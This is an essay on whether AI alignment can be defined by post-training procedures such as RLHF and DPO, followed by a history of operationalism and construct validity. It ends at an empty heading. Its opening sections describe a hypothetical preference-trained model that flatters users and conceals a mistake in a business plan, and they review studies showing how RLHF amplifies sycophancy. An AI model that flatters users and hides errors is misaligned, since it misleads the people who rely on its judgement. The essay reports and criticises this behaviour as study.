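# Should AI alignment be defined by the training procedures used to pursue it?

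## The question and how language models are trained after pretraining

In research on artificial intelligence, an AI system is aligned if it does, or tries to do, what the relevant people want. Definitions differ on which people count, and on whether the system must have the right aims or only the right effects. Since 2022, "alignment" has also been the name of a stage in making a language model, in which developers take a model that can predict text and train it to give the answers people prefer. Engineers often call a model "aligned" to mean that it has been through this stage. These two uses raise the question of whether alignment could be defined as having gone through the training.

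Models A and B are hypothetical language models. Model A has had preference training, in which people compared pairs of its answers and the developer trained it to produce more of the kind they picked. It flatters its users. If someone sends it a business plan with the monthly costs added up incorrectly, it compliments the plan and doesn't mention the error. Model B has only been trained to predict text. It rambles by default, but if the user puts a few examples of frank answers to other people's plans before the same request, it points out the error.

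On a procedure-based definition, a model counts as aligned because it has been through a given kind of training. Model A is then aligned and Model B is not, but anyone who wanted the plan checked would say the opposite. This doesn't make B a good product, since it is frank only while the prompt is in place, and one honest answer about a spreadsheet doesn't show how it would handle a request for help with a burglary. But the definition misclassifies the models on the one thing the user cared about, and it does so without anyone having looked at an answer.

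### Goal, procedure and measure

Part of the trouble is that discussions of alignment conflate a goal, a procedure and a measure. The goal is what developers want from the system. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, calls an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. This definition does not mention any training method. The procedure is what developers do to pursue the goal, such as collecting comparisons and adjusting the model's parameters. The measure is how someone checks the result.

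All three appear in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT. OpenAI soon reused its methods for ChatGPT. The researchers wanted a model that acts as its users intend, and their main measure was how often hired labellers preferred its answers. They acknowledged that the labellers, who had not written the prompts, could misjudge what a user meant. They also had no way to compare the model's answers with its beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true, not whether it was honest. The training and the final evaluation had slightly different aims too. Labellers put helpfulness first during training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation because those were what the researchers "really care about".

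When people apply the word "alignment" to training, they may be claiming that "alignment" is a name for the training, that the training is evidence of alignment, or that the training is what alignment means.

Researchers do use the word "alignment" for training procedures. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, has a chapter on the "Alignment Stage", and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces one training algorithm as an alternative "alignment method". But the name is little evidence that these procedures make a model aligned, just as a course of antibiotics is called a treatment whether or not the patient recovers.

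The claim about evidence is empirical and comes in degrees. If most models that go through the training end up doing what people want, then knowing that a model went through it is a reason to expect good behaviour, even though there can be exceptions like Model A. The claim about meaning allows no exceptions. If "aligned" just means "has had the training", then "the training failed to align Model A" is a contradiction, and a developer who finds the flattery has learned nothing about whether the model is aligned.

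Researchers can call the usual training after pretraining "alignment tuning" without holding that alignment means that training. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) uses the term this way, but also examines how well a model can be aligned without such training. That question would make no sense if being aligned just meant having been trained this way.

### From predicting text to answering questions

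How good the training is as evidence depends on what it does, and on whose judgement it feeds into the model. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens (words or pieces of words), given the tokens that came before. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ on a vast body of text so as to make this loss small:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

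Here $x_t$ is the token that came next in the text and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to each $x_t$.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by a researcher who has trained many open models, gives an example of what pretraining produces. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about the calendar for 2009. The text is plausible for a web page, but it is a poor answer to a question. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives the name and the dates of the two terms and stops.

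Human judgement enters pretraining through the millions of people who wrote the text and the developers who selected and filtered it. Nobody marks answers as good or bad, but the selection still matters for alignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that changing only the pretraining stage raises a model's scores on alignment tests.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write the answers they would like the model to give, and the developer trains the model to predict those answers token by token, using the same kind of loss as in pretraining. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this step. It hired about 40 contractors as labellers, chosen with a screening test, and its researchers wrote their instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The model therefore learns at this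 step to imitate answers that a small group of paid writers produced under the researchers' instructions.

### Learning from comparisons

Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. The model produces several answers to a prompt, and a labeller ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs to compare.

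The developer then trains a reward model on the pairs. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and puts out a single number $r(x,y)$. To turn scores into predictions about people, developers borrow the Bradley–Terry model of choice, on which the probability that a judge prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

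$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With $y_c$ as the answer the labeller chose and $y_r$ as the one they rejected, the loss for the pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the prompt is the business plan with the faulty sum. One answer corrects the sum, and the reward model scores it 1.2. The other praises the plan and scores 0.4. If the labeller picks the correction, the difference is 0.8, the predicted probability of that choice is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$. Training then widens the gap a little. If the labeller picks the praise, the difference is −0.8, the predicted probability is 0.31, and the loss is about 1.17. Training then changes the scores by more, raising the score of the praise and lowering that of the correction.

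The formula is the same in both cases. It has no term for whether the sum was wrong, so a wrong sum can affect the reward model only through the labeller's choice.

The labellers who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one labeller because of cost. Lambert and Calandra (2023) report in *The Alignment Ceiling* that reward models usually reach at best 60 to 75% accuracy on comparisons held back from training. Some of that shortfall must come from real disagreement between people, which no single score can represent.

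In the last step the reward model stands in for the labellers. The language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy and the symbol $\pi$, answers fresh prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high scores more likely. The aim is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

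averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The number $\beta$ fixes how heavily this counts. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is reliable only near the kind of answers on which they trained it.

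This objective has an exact best solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Go back to the business plan, and suppose labellers have picked praise often enough that it now leads the correction by 0.8. Suppose also that the starting model praises 30% of the time and corrects 70% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ the odds in favour of praise grow by a factor of $e^{1.6}$, about 5, and the trained model praises 68% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ it praises more than 99.9% of the time. A modest lean in the comparisons has become something close to a rule.

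This step adds no new human labels, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had none. Developers still choose the prompts, $\beta$ and when to stop. Lambert and Calandra object to the habit of treating a rising reward in this step as proof that the model is improving. The reward model, the policy and the evaluations are numerically separate, so developers need to check each time whether they move together.

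### Shorter routes and other judges

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip most of this machinery. They took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward, which gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is very hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, the term cancels. Substituting into the pairwise loss leaves a loss on the language model itself:

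$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, leaves out the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning and the sampling of new answers during training. It keeps the comparisons, the assumption about how preferences arise, $\beta$ and the reference model. The labellers' judgements still shape the model, directly and in a single stage, so if they preferred the praise, DPO makes praise more likely.

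Other methods change who or what judges the model's answers. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had an AI model compare answers for harmfulness using roughly ten written principles, but kept human labels for helpfulness. The harmfulness judgements then depend partly on whoever wrote the principles, which the researchers say they chose in a "fairly ad hoc" way, and partly on how the judging model interprets them. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the reward model with a program that checks whether an answer is right, as is possible in mathematics, so the training signal depends on who picks the problems and writes the checker. *PaperGym* (2026) describes this kind of reinforcement learning as the dominant form of post-training for reasoning.

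Developers now combine these methods in different orders. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study that compares models before and after post-training, lists the training stages of several open models. OLMo 2 7B went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning before DPO, followed by "a final alignment stage". One version of OLMo 3 7B had reinforcement learning but no supervised fine-tuning. Anyone who defines alignment by the training procedure has to say which of these sequences qualifies.

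### How realistic the two models are

Model A is plausible. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task. All five tended to be sycophantic, matching the user's views at the expense of the truth. People and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the exact solution above to work out when the training makes this worse. When the penalty is strong, agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common if the starting model's agreeing answers score higher on average than its correcting ones. When the penalty is weak, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can be enough. The size of the shift also depends on the starting model, and if that model never agrees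 with the false belief, there is no agreement for training to amplify. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) offers some support from inside a network. It found that the components that carry a user's stated opinion into the answer were already at work in the pretrained model, and that post-training roughly doubled the average effect of the strongest early ones, from 0.051 to 0.116.

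How often the condition holds in real data is less clear than the usual account of flattery suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three sets of human comparisons. They subtracted the share of pairs in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one set and 1.5 in another, ties were the most common result, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was +23.4 points among voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a set gathered from annotators in five countries. Training on those two sets with the same procedure could plausibly push a model in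 opposite directions. This is awkward for any definition that specifies the procedure but not whose comparisons it uses.

Researchers have also studied models similar to Model B. Askell and colleagues gave pretrained models a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 made-up conversations with a good assistant, and the models' scores on tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness rose. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour. Lin and colleagues used only three examples and a short set of general instructions. On 1,000 test requests, strong pretrained models prompted in this way matched or beat versions that had been fine-tuned, including one that had also been through RLHF. Lin and colleagues also compared a tuned Llama 2 model with its untuned original and found that 77.7% of the tokens the tuned model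 produced were also the ones the original ranked most likely. Most of the differences were stylistic, such as greetings, connecting words and disclaimers. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reviews the growing body of work of this kind.

None of this shows that a prompt can generally replace training. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) repeated the three-example method on more models, and the fine-tuned versions did better in most cases. Lambert thinks people were wrong in 2023 to believe that post-training only adjusts style, since reinforcement learning can now teach a pretrained model to reason at length and score higher on hard problems. Askell and colleagues had a worry closer to Model B, that a prompt may get a model to imitate an honest assistant without making it honest about itself. The model might imply,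 for example, that it can book a flight when it can't.

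## Bridgman's operationalism and its critics, from 1927

Physicists and psychologists argued over whether a procedure can define a concept long before 2022. The best-known claim that it can is in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), where the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". By operations he chiefly meant measurements. On this view, which others later named operationalism, a table's length is whatever the procedure for measuring length yields, and the table has no separate, real length that a properly performed measurement could get wrong.

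### Why Bridgman tied meaning to measurement

Bridgman won the Nobel Prize in 1946 for his work on how materials behave under very high pressure. His apparatus reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had produced before, and the existing gauges all broke down at those pressures. As Hasok Chang recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman had to establish one new measure after another as he kept breaking his own records. He therefore had good reason to ask what a figure for pressure means before there is any way to measure it.

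Bridgman took a similar lesson from Einstein's special theory of relativity. If two events happen in the same place, an observer can see whether they coincide. If they happen far apart, the observer needs a further procedure. Einstein's was to call the events simultaneous if light from each reaches the point midway between them at the same time. Suppose lightning strikes both ends of a moving train. Someone standing beside the track, halfway between the places where it struck, receives both flashes at once and judges the strikes simultaneous. A passenger in the middle of the train is moving towards the flash from the front and meets it first, so the same procedure leads the passenger to judge that the front strike came earlier, and neither observer is mistaken.

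Physicists before Einstein had assumed that two events were either simultaneous or not, for all observers. Bridgman thought they would have seen the problem with that assumption, without any new experiment, if they had asked how anyone would check it. He applied the same test to Newton's absolute time, which "flows equably without regard to anything external". Every method of measuring time is relative to something, so no method could give the absolute time of an event. Bridgman concluded that the phrase "absolute time" was meaningless, which is a stronger claim than that absolute time doesn't exist.

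The simultaneity case shows that a familiar word may have no definite application in new circumstances until someone says how to apply it there. It doesn't show Bridgman's stronger claim, that the way of applying the word is all the word means.

### Length by ruler and by light

Bridgman's main example was length. To measure a house, you lay a rod against the wall, mark where it ends, move it along and count how many times it fits. The rod has to be at its standard temperature, or you have to correct for the difference.

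For a large piece of land, surveyors instead measure a baseline with a tape, sight a distant object from both ends, and calculate the distance from the angles. Suppose the baseline is 100 metres long and the surveyor sights a tree at 60 degrees from each end. The three points form an equilateral triangle, so the tree is 100 metres from either end. This calculation assumes that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry holds for beams of light. The distance to the moon can't practically be measured with a rod, but one can time a light signal. Light takes about 2.56 seconds to get there and back, and half of that multiplied by the speed of light gives about 384,000 kilometres.

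Bridgman held that two sets of operations make two concepts, and that "strictly there should be a separate name" for each. He called length measured with a rod tactual and length measured by surveying optical. He allowed physicists to use one word for both as long as the two procedures give the same number, within experimental error, wherever both are possible. A tree that a surveyor puts 100 metres away meets this condition, because someone can walk out to it with a tape and get the same result. But for Bridgman the agreement only made the shared name convenient. A more accurate experiment might reveal a difference, and only the optical procedure works at the distance of a star, so there is nothing to compare it with. He wanted physicists to "remain aware of these joints in our conceptual structure" so that another discovery like Einstein's would not find them unprepared.

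### Intelligence, discrimination and hunger

Psychologists took up operationalism more eagerly than physicists did, and one of them had come close to it before Bridgman's book appeared. In 1923 Edwin Boring, who taught at Harvard, wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a narrow starting definition, until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it by using correlations. If people's scores for some other ability partly matched their intelligence scores, he took that ability to depend partly on intelligence and partly on something else.

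Boring also mentioned army surgeons who had scored low on the tests but were competent. He thought of tested intelligence as something like power in physics, the work done in a given time, and supposed that the surgeons had reached their skill relatively late, so he did not conclude that the tests had misjudged them. A definition this narrow protects the tests from such counterexamples, which makes it easier to start research but does little to help anyone find out whether the tests are any good.

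Boring's student S. S. Stevens turned the approach into a programme in two 1935 papers, where he called for one last revolution in psychology that would "put an end to the possibility of revolutions". In *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, Verhaegh shows from Boring's comments on the drafts that the slogan was Boring's. Stevens wanted psychologists to define every concept by public, repeatable operations, and he held that every operation comes down to discrimination, or telling things apart. Green's history of operationism in psychology, *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (1992), illustrates the idea with an angry man. If two observers can't agree whether he is angry, they can ask whether he is violent, then whether his movements are swift and sudden, and so on down until they agree.

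Bridgman disliked how Stevens had interpreted his book. Stevens valued operations because they were public, whereas Bridgman thought that the checking and judging in science were "as private as my toothache". By May 1936 Bridgman had told a colleague that he wanted nothing more to do with Stevens.

Edward Tolman, who studied rats at Berkeley, used operations more loosely. He measured a rat's hunger by the time since its last feeding, without denying that hunger is also a feeling. He also measured it by how often the rat would run across an electrified grid to get food. The number of crossings rose for the first 48 hours without food, stayed about level until 96 hours, and then fell. If hunger is just the number of crossings, then it stops growing after two days without food and declines after four. Green calls this nonsense. He thinks the rats had reached a limit on how much they could run,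 not on how hungry they could get, and later grew weak.

Under Bridgman's rule, the two measures define two different concepts, so it is no puzzle that they move together for two days and then diverge. Tolman's theory, as Green reads it, treats both measures as signs of one state inside the rat. Bridgman had introduced operations to replace unobserved things of this kind, so Green writes that Tolman "turned operationism inside-out".

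### Better and worse ways to measure

The philosopher L. J. Russell reviewed Bridgman's book in 1928 and raised an objection that many later critics repeated. Schlesinger (1967), in *Operationalism*, reports it in a sentence. With its steps written out, it runs as follows:

1. Scientists judge some procedures for measuring a quantity to be better than others.
2. One procedure can be a better measure than another only if there is something that both of them measure.
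3. If a concept is nothing more than a procedure, two procedures have no such thing in common.
4. So either these judgements make no sense, or a concept is more than a procedure.

Most people would say, for instance, that a digital watch measures time better than a spring-driven one. Bridgman replied, at a 1945 symposium on operationism, that he would rather call operations useful or non-useful than good or bad. This weakens the first premise a little, because someone can prefer the digital watch without any theory of what time is. But it is hard to explain what the watch is more useful for without mentioning time.

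Russell also challenged the rule that two procedures define two concepts. If a ruler and a surveyor's triangle measure different things, then so do two rulers, or one ruler used by two people, or one ruler used by the same person on Monday and on Tuesday. Agreement between any of these would then mean no more than a thermometer in someone's mouth and a tape measure around their chest both reading 37.

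In the 1950s some psychologists adopted "converging operations". They stopped defining a state by a single measure and instead took several and looked for agreement among them. R. C. Grace has since argued that this solves the problem with operationism. Green, in *Operationism again*, a reply to Grace, agrees that taking several measures is good practice but denies that it saves the doctrine, because if there is no concept apart from the operations, the measures have nothing to converge on and their agreement shows nothing.

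Green's point seems right against the strict doctrine, but Bridgman's own book was less strict than its slogan. In it, he counted the stress inside a solid body as physically real, though physicists know it only by inference, because they can infer it through several independent operations. He denied the same status to the electric field because it is detected only through the forces and charges that define it. This reasoning is close to the thinking behind converging operations. It also treats stress as one thing with many measures, which the rule about two concepts does not allow.

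### Whether a measure can be wrong

Donald Gillies (1972) pointed out that under strict operationalism, no measure could be invalid. A measure is valid if it measures the concept it is supposed to measure, and strict operationalism defines the concept as the measure itself, so every measure is valid by definition. Yet scientists do find measures invalid, as Green does with the grid crossings of a rat that has gone four days without food.

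The organizers of the 1945 symposium asked participants what it could mean to improve a test if there are no criteria outside the test itself. According to Green's table of the replies, Boring said that one improves a test by establishing its equivalence to something else, and Bridgman said that an operation was only the start of a process of "spiral approximation". Both answers concede that improving a test requires something beyond it, either another measure or a target that successive measures approach.

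In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang describes a case from physics involving the eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood. Wedgwood's kilns were so hot that mercury thermometers failed, much as Bridgman's gauges did. He noticed that clay shrinks at high temperatures and based a new scale on the shrinkage, with zero at red heat. When people asked what his numbers meant in ordinary degrees, he linked the two scales using the expansion of silver, whose range overlapped with both. This conversion gave a temperature of 21,877°F for his air-furnace.

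The chemist John Frederic Daniell didn't believe figures such as Wedgwood's melting point for silver, which was four and a half times the temperature of red heat. Anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red. Getting from one to the other took far too little extra fuel and air to explain such a gap.

Daniell's complaint is an argument against Bridgman. If temperature in a kiln meant nothing more than the reading on Wedgwood's scale, Daniell would have contradicted himself by saying that the reading was far too high. But his claim made sense, so the word must have meant more than the reading, even where no other thermometer worked. The rest of its meaning came from people's knowledge that burning more fuel generally makes things hotter and that hot things cool when taken out of the fire. A strict operationalist could reply that Daniell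 was using a different concept of temperature, but that would mean he and Wedgwood were not disagreeing, when they plainly were.

Bridgman qualified this claim in 1938. He wrote that his statement that a concept is synonymous with its operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". To know what he meant by a term, one had to know the conditions under which he would use it. On this view, measuring is one of many uses of a term, and a potter stoking a kiln is also using the concept of temperature. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who was otherwise sympathetic to operational analysis, agreed in 1945 that the claim of synonymy "cannot be taken literally", and added that nobody had found an equally explicit statement to replace it. The passage appears in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*.

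### One temperature or many

Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that science could not work under Bridgman's rule that different measuring procedures define different concepts. A mercury thermometer relies on the expansion of a liquid, and a platinum one on the change in a wire's electrical resistance. Under the rule, these instruments measure two different temperatures, and every new design adds another. Hempel called the resulting multiplication of concepts "theoretically endless". Science aims to give a simple and unified account of what we observe by finding laws that connect a small number of concepts. Bridgman's rule would defeat that aim by requiring, for example, a separate law of melting for each type of thermometer.

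Bridgman thought unity had to be demonstrated, not assumed. Two procedures might measure the same aspect of nature, but physicists have to find that out, and he doubted that nature was simple enough for the tidy account Hempel wanted. Chang goes further in Bridgman's defence, arguing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that careful attention to operations is the safest way to extend a concept into new territory, one link at a time, and so a way to achieve unity where nature permits it. This is sound advice for experimenters, and it preserves the best part of Bridgman's worry about pressure gauges.

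This defence doesn't meet another of Hempel's arguments. As scientists discover more laws, they often find reason to change the procedure they first used to pick out a concept. For example, physicists know that heat makes metal expand, so they correct a length measured with Bridgman's rod on a hot day. If length were just the number of times the rod fits, this correction would replace one concept with another, and we couldn't say, as we rightly do, that physicists had learned to measure length better. In earlier work Hempel had written of the "openness of meaning" of scientific terms. Green concludes that if scientists fixed the whole meaning of their terms in advance, they would have nothing left to discover.

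### What counts as an operation

Bridgman's view leaves unclear what counts as an operation. In 1953, at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the Yale physicist Henry Margenau presented this as a dilemma for operationalism as a general philosophy. If only laboratory procedures count, operationalism is too restrictive, because physicists need concepts with no such procedure of their own, such as the wavefunction of quantum mechanics. If calculation and reasoning also count, it is trivial, because it is hard to think of a scientific concept that would fail the test.

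Bridgman had always allowed for what he called "paper-and-pencil" operations, and he now said that theorists were free to invent what they liked as long as the theory connected to instruments at some point. The physicist R. B. Lindsay pointed out that this was Einstein's position. This was awkward for Bridgman, who had accused Einstein a few years earlier of betraying the operational point of view in his general theory of relativity. Einstein had answered that a physical theory can be good without an operational test for each of its statements.

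Psychologists faced a sharper form of the same dilemma, because their experiments depend on spoken instructions and answers. If talk counts as an operation, it is hard to see why a subject's report of their own feelings should not count, yet much of operationism's attraction had been that it kept such reports out. If talk doesn't count, many of the experiments are ruled out as well.

At the 1953 meeting Bridgman disowned the doctrine, though not the way of thinking behind it. He said that he had "created a Frankenstein" and that he abhorred the word "operationalism" because it seemed to imply a dogma. Schlesinger reports the complaint that the weakened version was a platitude, since no scientist would ever have accepted a concept with no bearing on anything observable. He thinks the weakened version still had some substance, because a physicist who regards measurements as the thing itself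 will expect different results from one who regards them as only indirect signs of it.

### What psychologists kept

Operational definitions remained in use after operationalism fell out of favor. Green took about 20 research design textbooks from library shelves and found that 19 presented such definitions as central to good scientific practice, while few gave the objections serious attention.

Uljana Feest, a philosopher of science, thinks the practice makes sense if it isn't read as a theory of meaning. On her account, psychologists who offered operational definitions were "partially and temporarily specifying their usage" of a concept, by saying which observations they would treat, for now, as signs of the thing they wanted to study. Tolman's use of time since feeding as a measure of hunger fits this description well. Experimenters could use it to make some rats hungrier than others and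 still find out later that it was a poor measure in certain conditions. This reading avoids the objections of Russell, Gillies and Hempel, because two signs can indicate the same thing, one can be better than the other, and scientists can drop either when they know more.

Green would call this a retreat. He argues that if blood pressure is only a sign of anger, psychologists are back where they were before Bridgman, with an unobserved state and some indirect ways of measuring it, and "operational definition" is the wrong name for what they are doing. He and Feest disagree less than it seems, because she is defending a practice while he is attacking a doctrine, and neither thinks that hunger is the same thing as hours without food. But a psychologist who accepts this still needs some way to decide whether hours without food are a good sign of hunger. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl took up that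 problem in 1955.

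## Construct validity from 1955: judging a measure of something unseen

People usually check a measure by comparing it with a better one. A psychologist who doubts that hours without food are a good sign of hunger can't do this, because nobody has a better measure of hunger. Personality tests have the same problem. Psychologists have no measure of anxiety that they all accept, and if someone proposed one, the others would ask how good it was.

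In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association was working out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, explained the committee's main new idea at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They called an attribute such as anxiety a construct, meaning "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A test has construct validity to the degree that evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of the construct.

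### Four kinds of validation

The committee distinguished four kinds of validation. In predictive validation, an employer who wants to know which applicants will do a job well has them manipulate blocks, then compares their scores with their later performance. Concurrent validation compares two measurements made at about the same time, as when a teacher checks whether a multiple-choice spelling test could replace dictation. In content validation, the test maker shows that the questions are a fair sample of some body of material, such as the words a class has studied that year. Investigators use construct validation when they don't accept any outcome or body of material as a full definition of the attribute they want to measure.

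The first three kinds of validity all require someone to accept a standard as given, which is operationalism on a small scale. This does the employer no harm, because job performance is what he cares about. It causes trouble when the standard is only another sign of the thing being measured.

Suppose a psychologist believes that patients who count the dots in a dotted figure are compulsively rigid, and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him rigid. The psychiatrist explains that the man was rather easy-going but leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots, so the disagreement is no reason to think the test is wrong. If the dot-counting and the ratings generally agree, that shows at most that they have something in common.

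### The anxiety example

Cronbach and Meehl's main example is an imaginary test, X. It correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means that two measures show no tendency to rise and fall together, and 1 means that they rise and fall perfectly together.) That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating. But someone who offers it as evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety has to consider other explanations. For example, X might measure academic aspiration, and ambitious students might sweat more because they care more about exams.

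Cronbach and Meehl then add results from further studies. Scores on X correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, .55 with how much painful electric shocks impair their thinking, and .68 with the Taylor Anxiety scale, an existing test. Average scores are highest among patients diagnosed with anxiety, followed by those with reactive depression, people without a diagnosis, and those with a psychopathic personality. Sweating at the threat of failing psychology correlates .60 with sweating at the threat of failing mathematics.

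An ambitious student would presumably sweat over mathematics too, so the .60 fits either explanation. But the result with shocks favours anxiety, because there is no obvious reason why ambition should make people think worse when they are in pain.

The main evidence against interpreting X as academic aspiration is that its correlations with students' social class, career aims and values are negligible. If X measured aspiration, we would expect it to be related to them. Cronbach and Meehl therefore think it "fairly safe" to reject aspiration. The same results would have counted against anxiety if the theory of anxiety had predicted a connection with, say, social class.

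Cronbach and Meehl wanted this process to produce an estimate of how much of the variation in a test's scores comes from the construct, rather than a verdict that the test "is valid". Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. For example, suppose a test is meant to measure creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge. If the test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% of its reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If it also correlates .60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that demands some creativity, the lower bound for the relevant share is 36%. The relevant share then lies between 36% and 84%. Even this wide range is tentative, because the test and the puzzle may also share something other than creativity.

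### The nomological network

To choose between anxiety and aspiration, a psychologist needs to know what each would lead people to do. Those predictions come from a system of laws that Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network. Some of the laws connect a construct with something observable, for example that anxious people sweat more under threat. Others connect two constructs, or two observable things. At least some of the laws must involve observations, or nobody could check the theory's predictions. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the whole network, so no single test defines it.

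This also explains why scientists can use one word for several procedures, although Bridgman wanted a separate name for each. Physicists can't measure the temperature of the sun in the same way as the temperature of a gas in a laboratory, but they call both "temperature" because their theory connects both procedures to one quantity.

The Psychopathic Deviate scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a psychiatric questionnaire, shows what a construct adds to a list of outcomes. Psychologists developed the scale using hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found high scores among Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, high school students whose classmates considered them irresponsible, and professional actors. High scores also predicted dropping out of school and, among nurses, that supervisors would describe them as unafraid of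 mental patients. Cronbach and Meehl challenged readers to write one behavioural criterion that covers "both trigger-happy hunters and Broadway actors". Yet they thought any clinician who knew the scale could have guessed all these results from a rough idea of the personality behind them. Their evidence for this is less specific than it sounds, since experts asked about the hunters would predict a high score on this scale, on another one, or on both.

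Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychologists' networks were crude and only half explicit. They wrote that psychologists could say what anxiety is once they knew all the laws involving it, and that until then its meaning would stay somewhat vague. People may also use the same word with different networks in mind. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault on others, and a second also includes hostility that people repress. If high scorers on a test turn out to have a lot of hostility they never act on, that could convince the second that the test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. More data won't settle their disagreement unless they first say what they each mean by the word.

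### When a prediction fails

If a test doesn't behave as the network predicts, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have tested the prediction poorly.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with the Rorschach inkblot test. The orthodox theory of paranoia at the time predicted that paranoid patients would more often give inkblot answers that interpreters read as signs of homosexuality. A study that finds no such difference casts doubt on the link between the signs and the theory, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong. If many independent findings support the theory, the psychologist should give up the signs, but if the test has a long record of success, it may be more reasonable to change the theory.

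Someone attached to a test can abuse this freedom to choose what to revise by always blaming the theory. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test maker thinking "so much the worse for the theory", and warn that "This way lies delusion" unless that person goes on to work with a better theory. They also require anyone who changes the theory or the scoring to collect fresh data, so that the change does more than fit the results that prompted it. If negative results continue, the test maker has to give up the claim. While the test maker decides what to revise, other people shouldn't use the test to make final decisions about anyone, since for them the burden of proof is on the test.

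### How a measure can overtake its first standard

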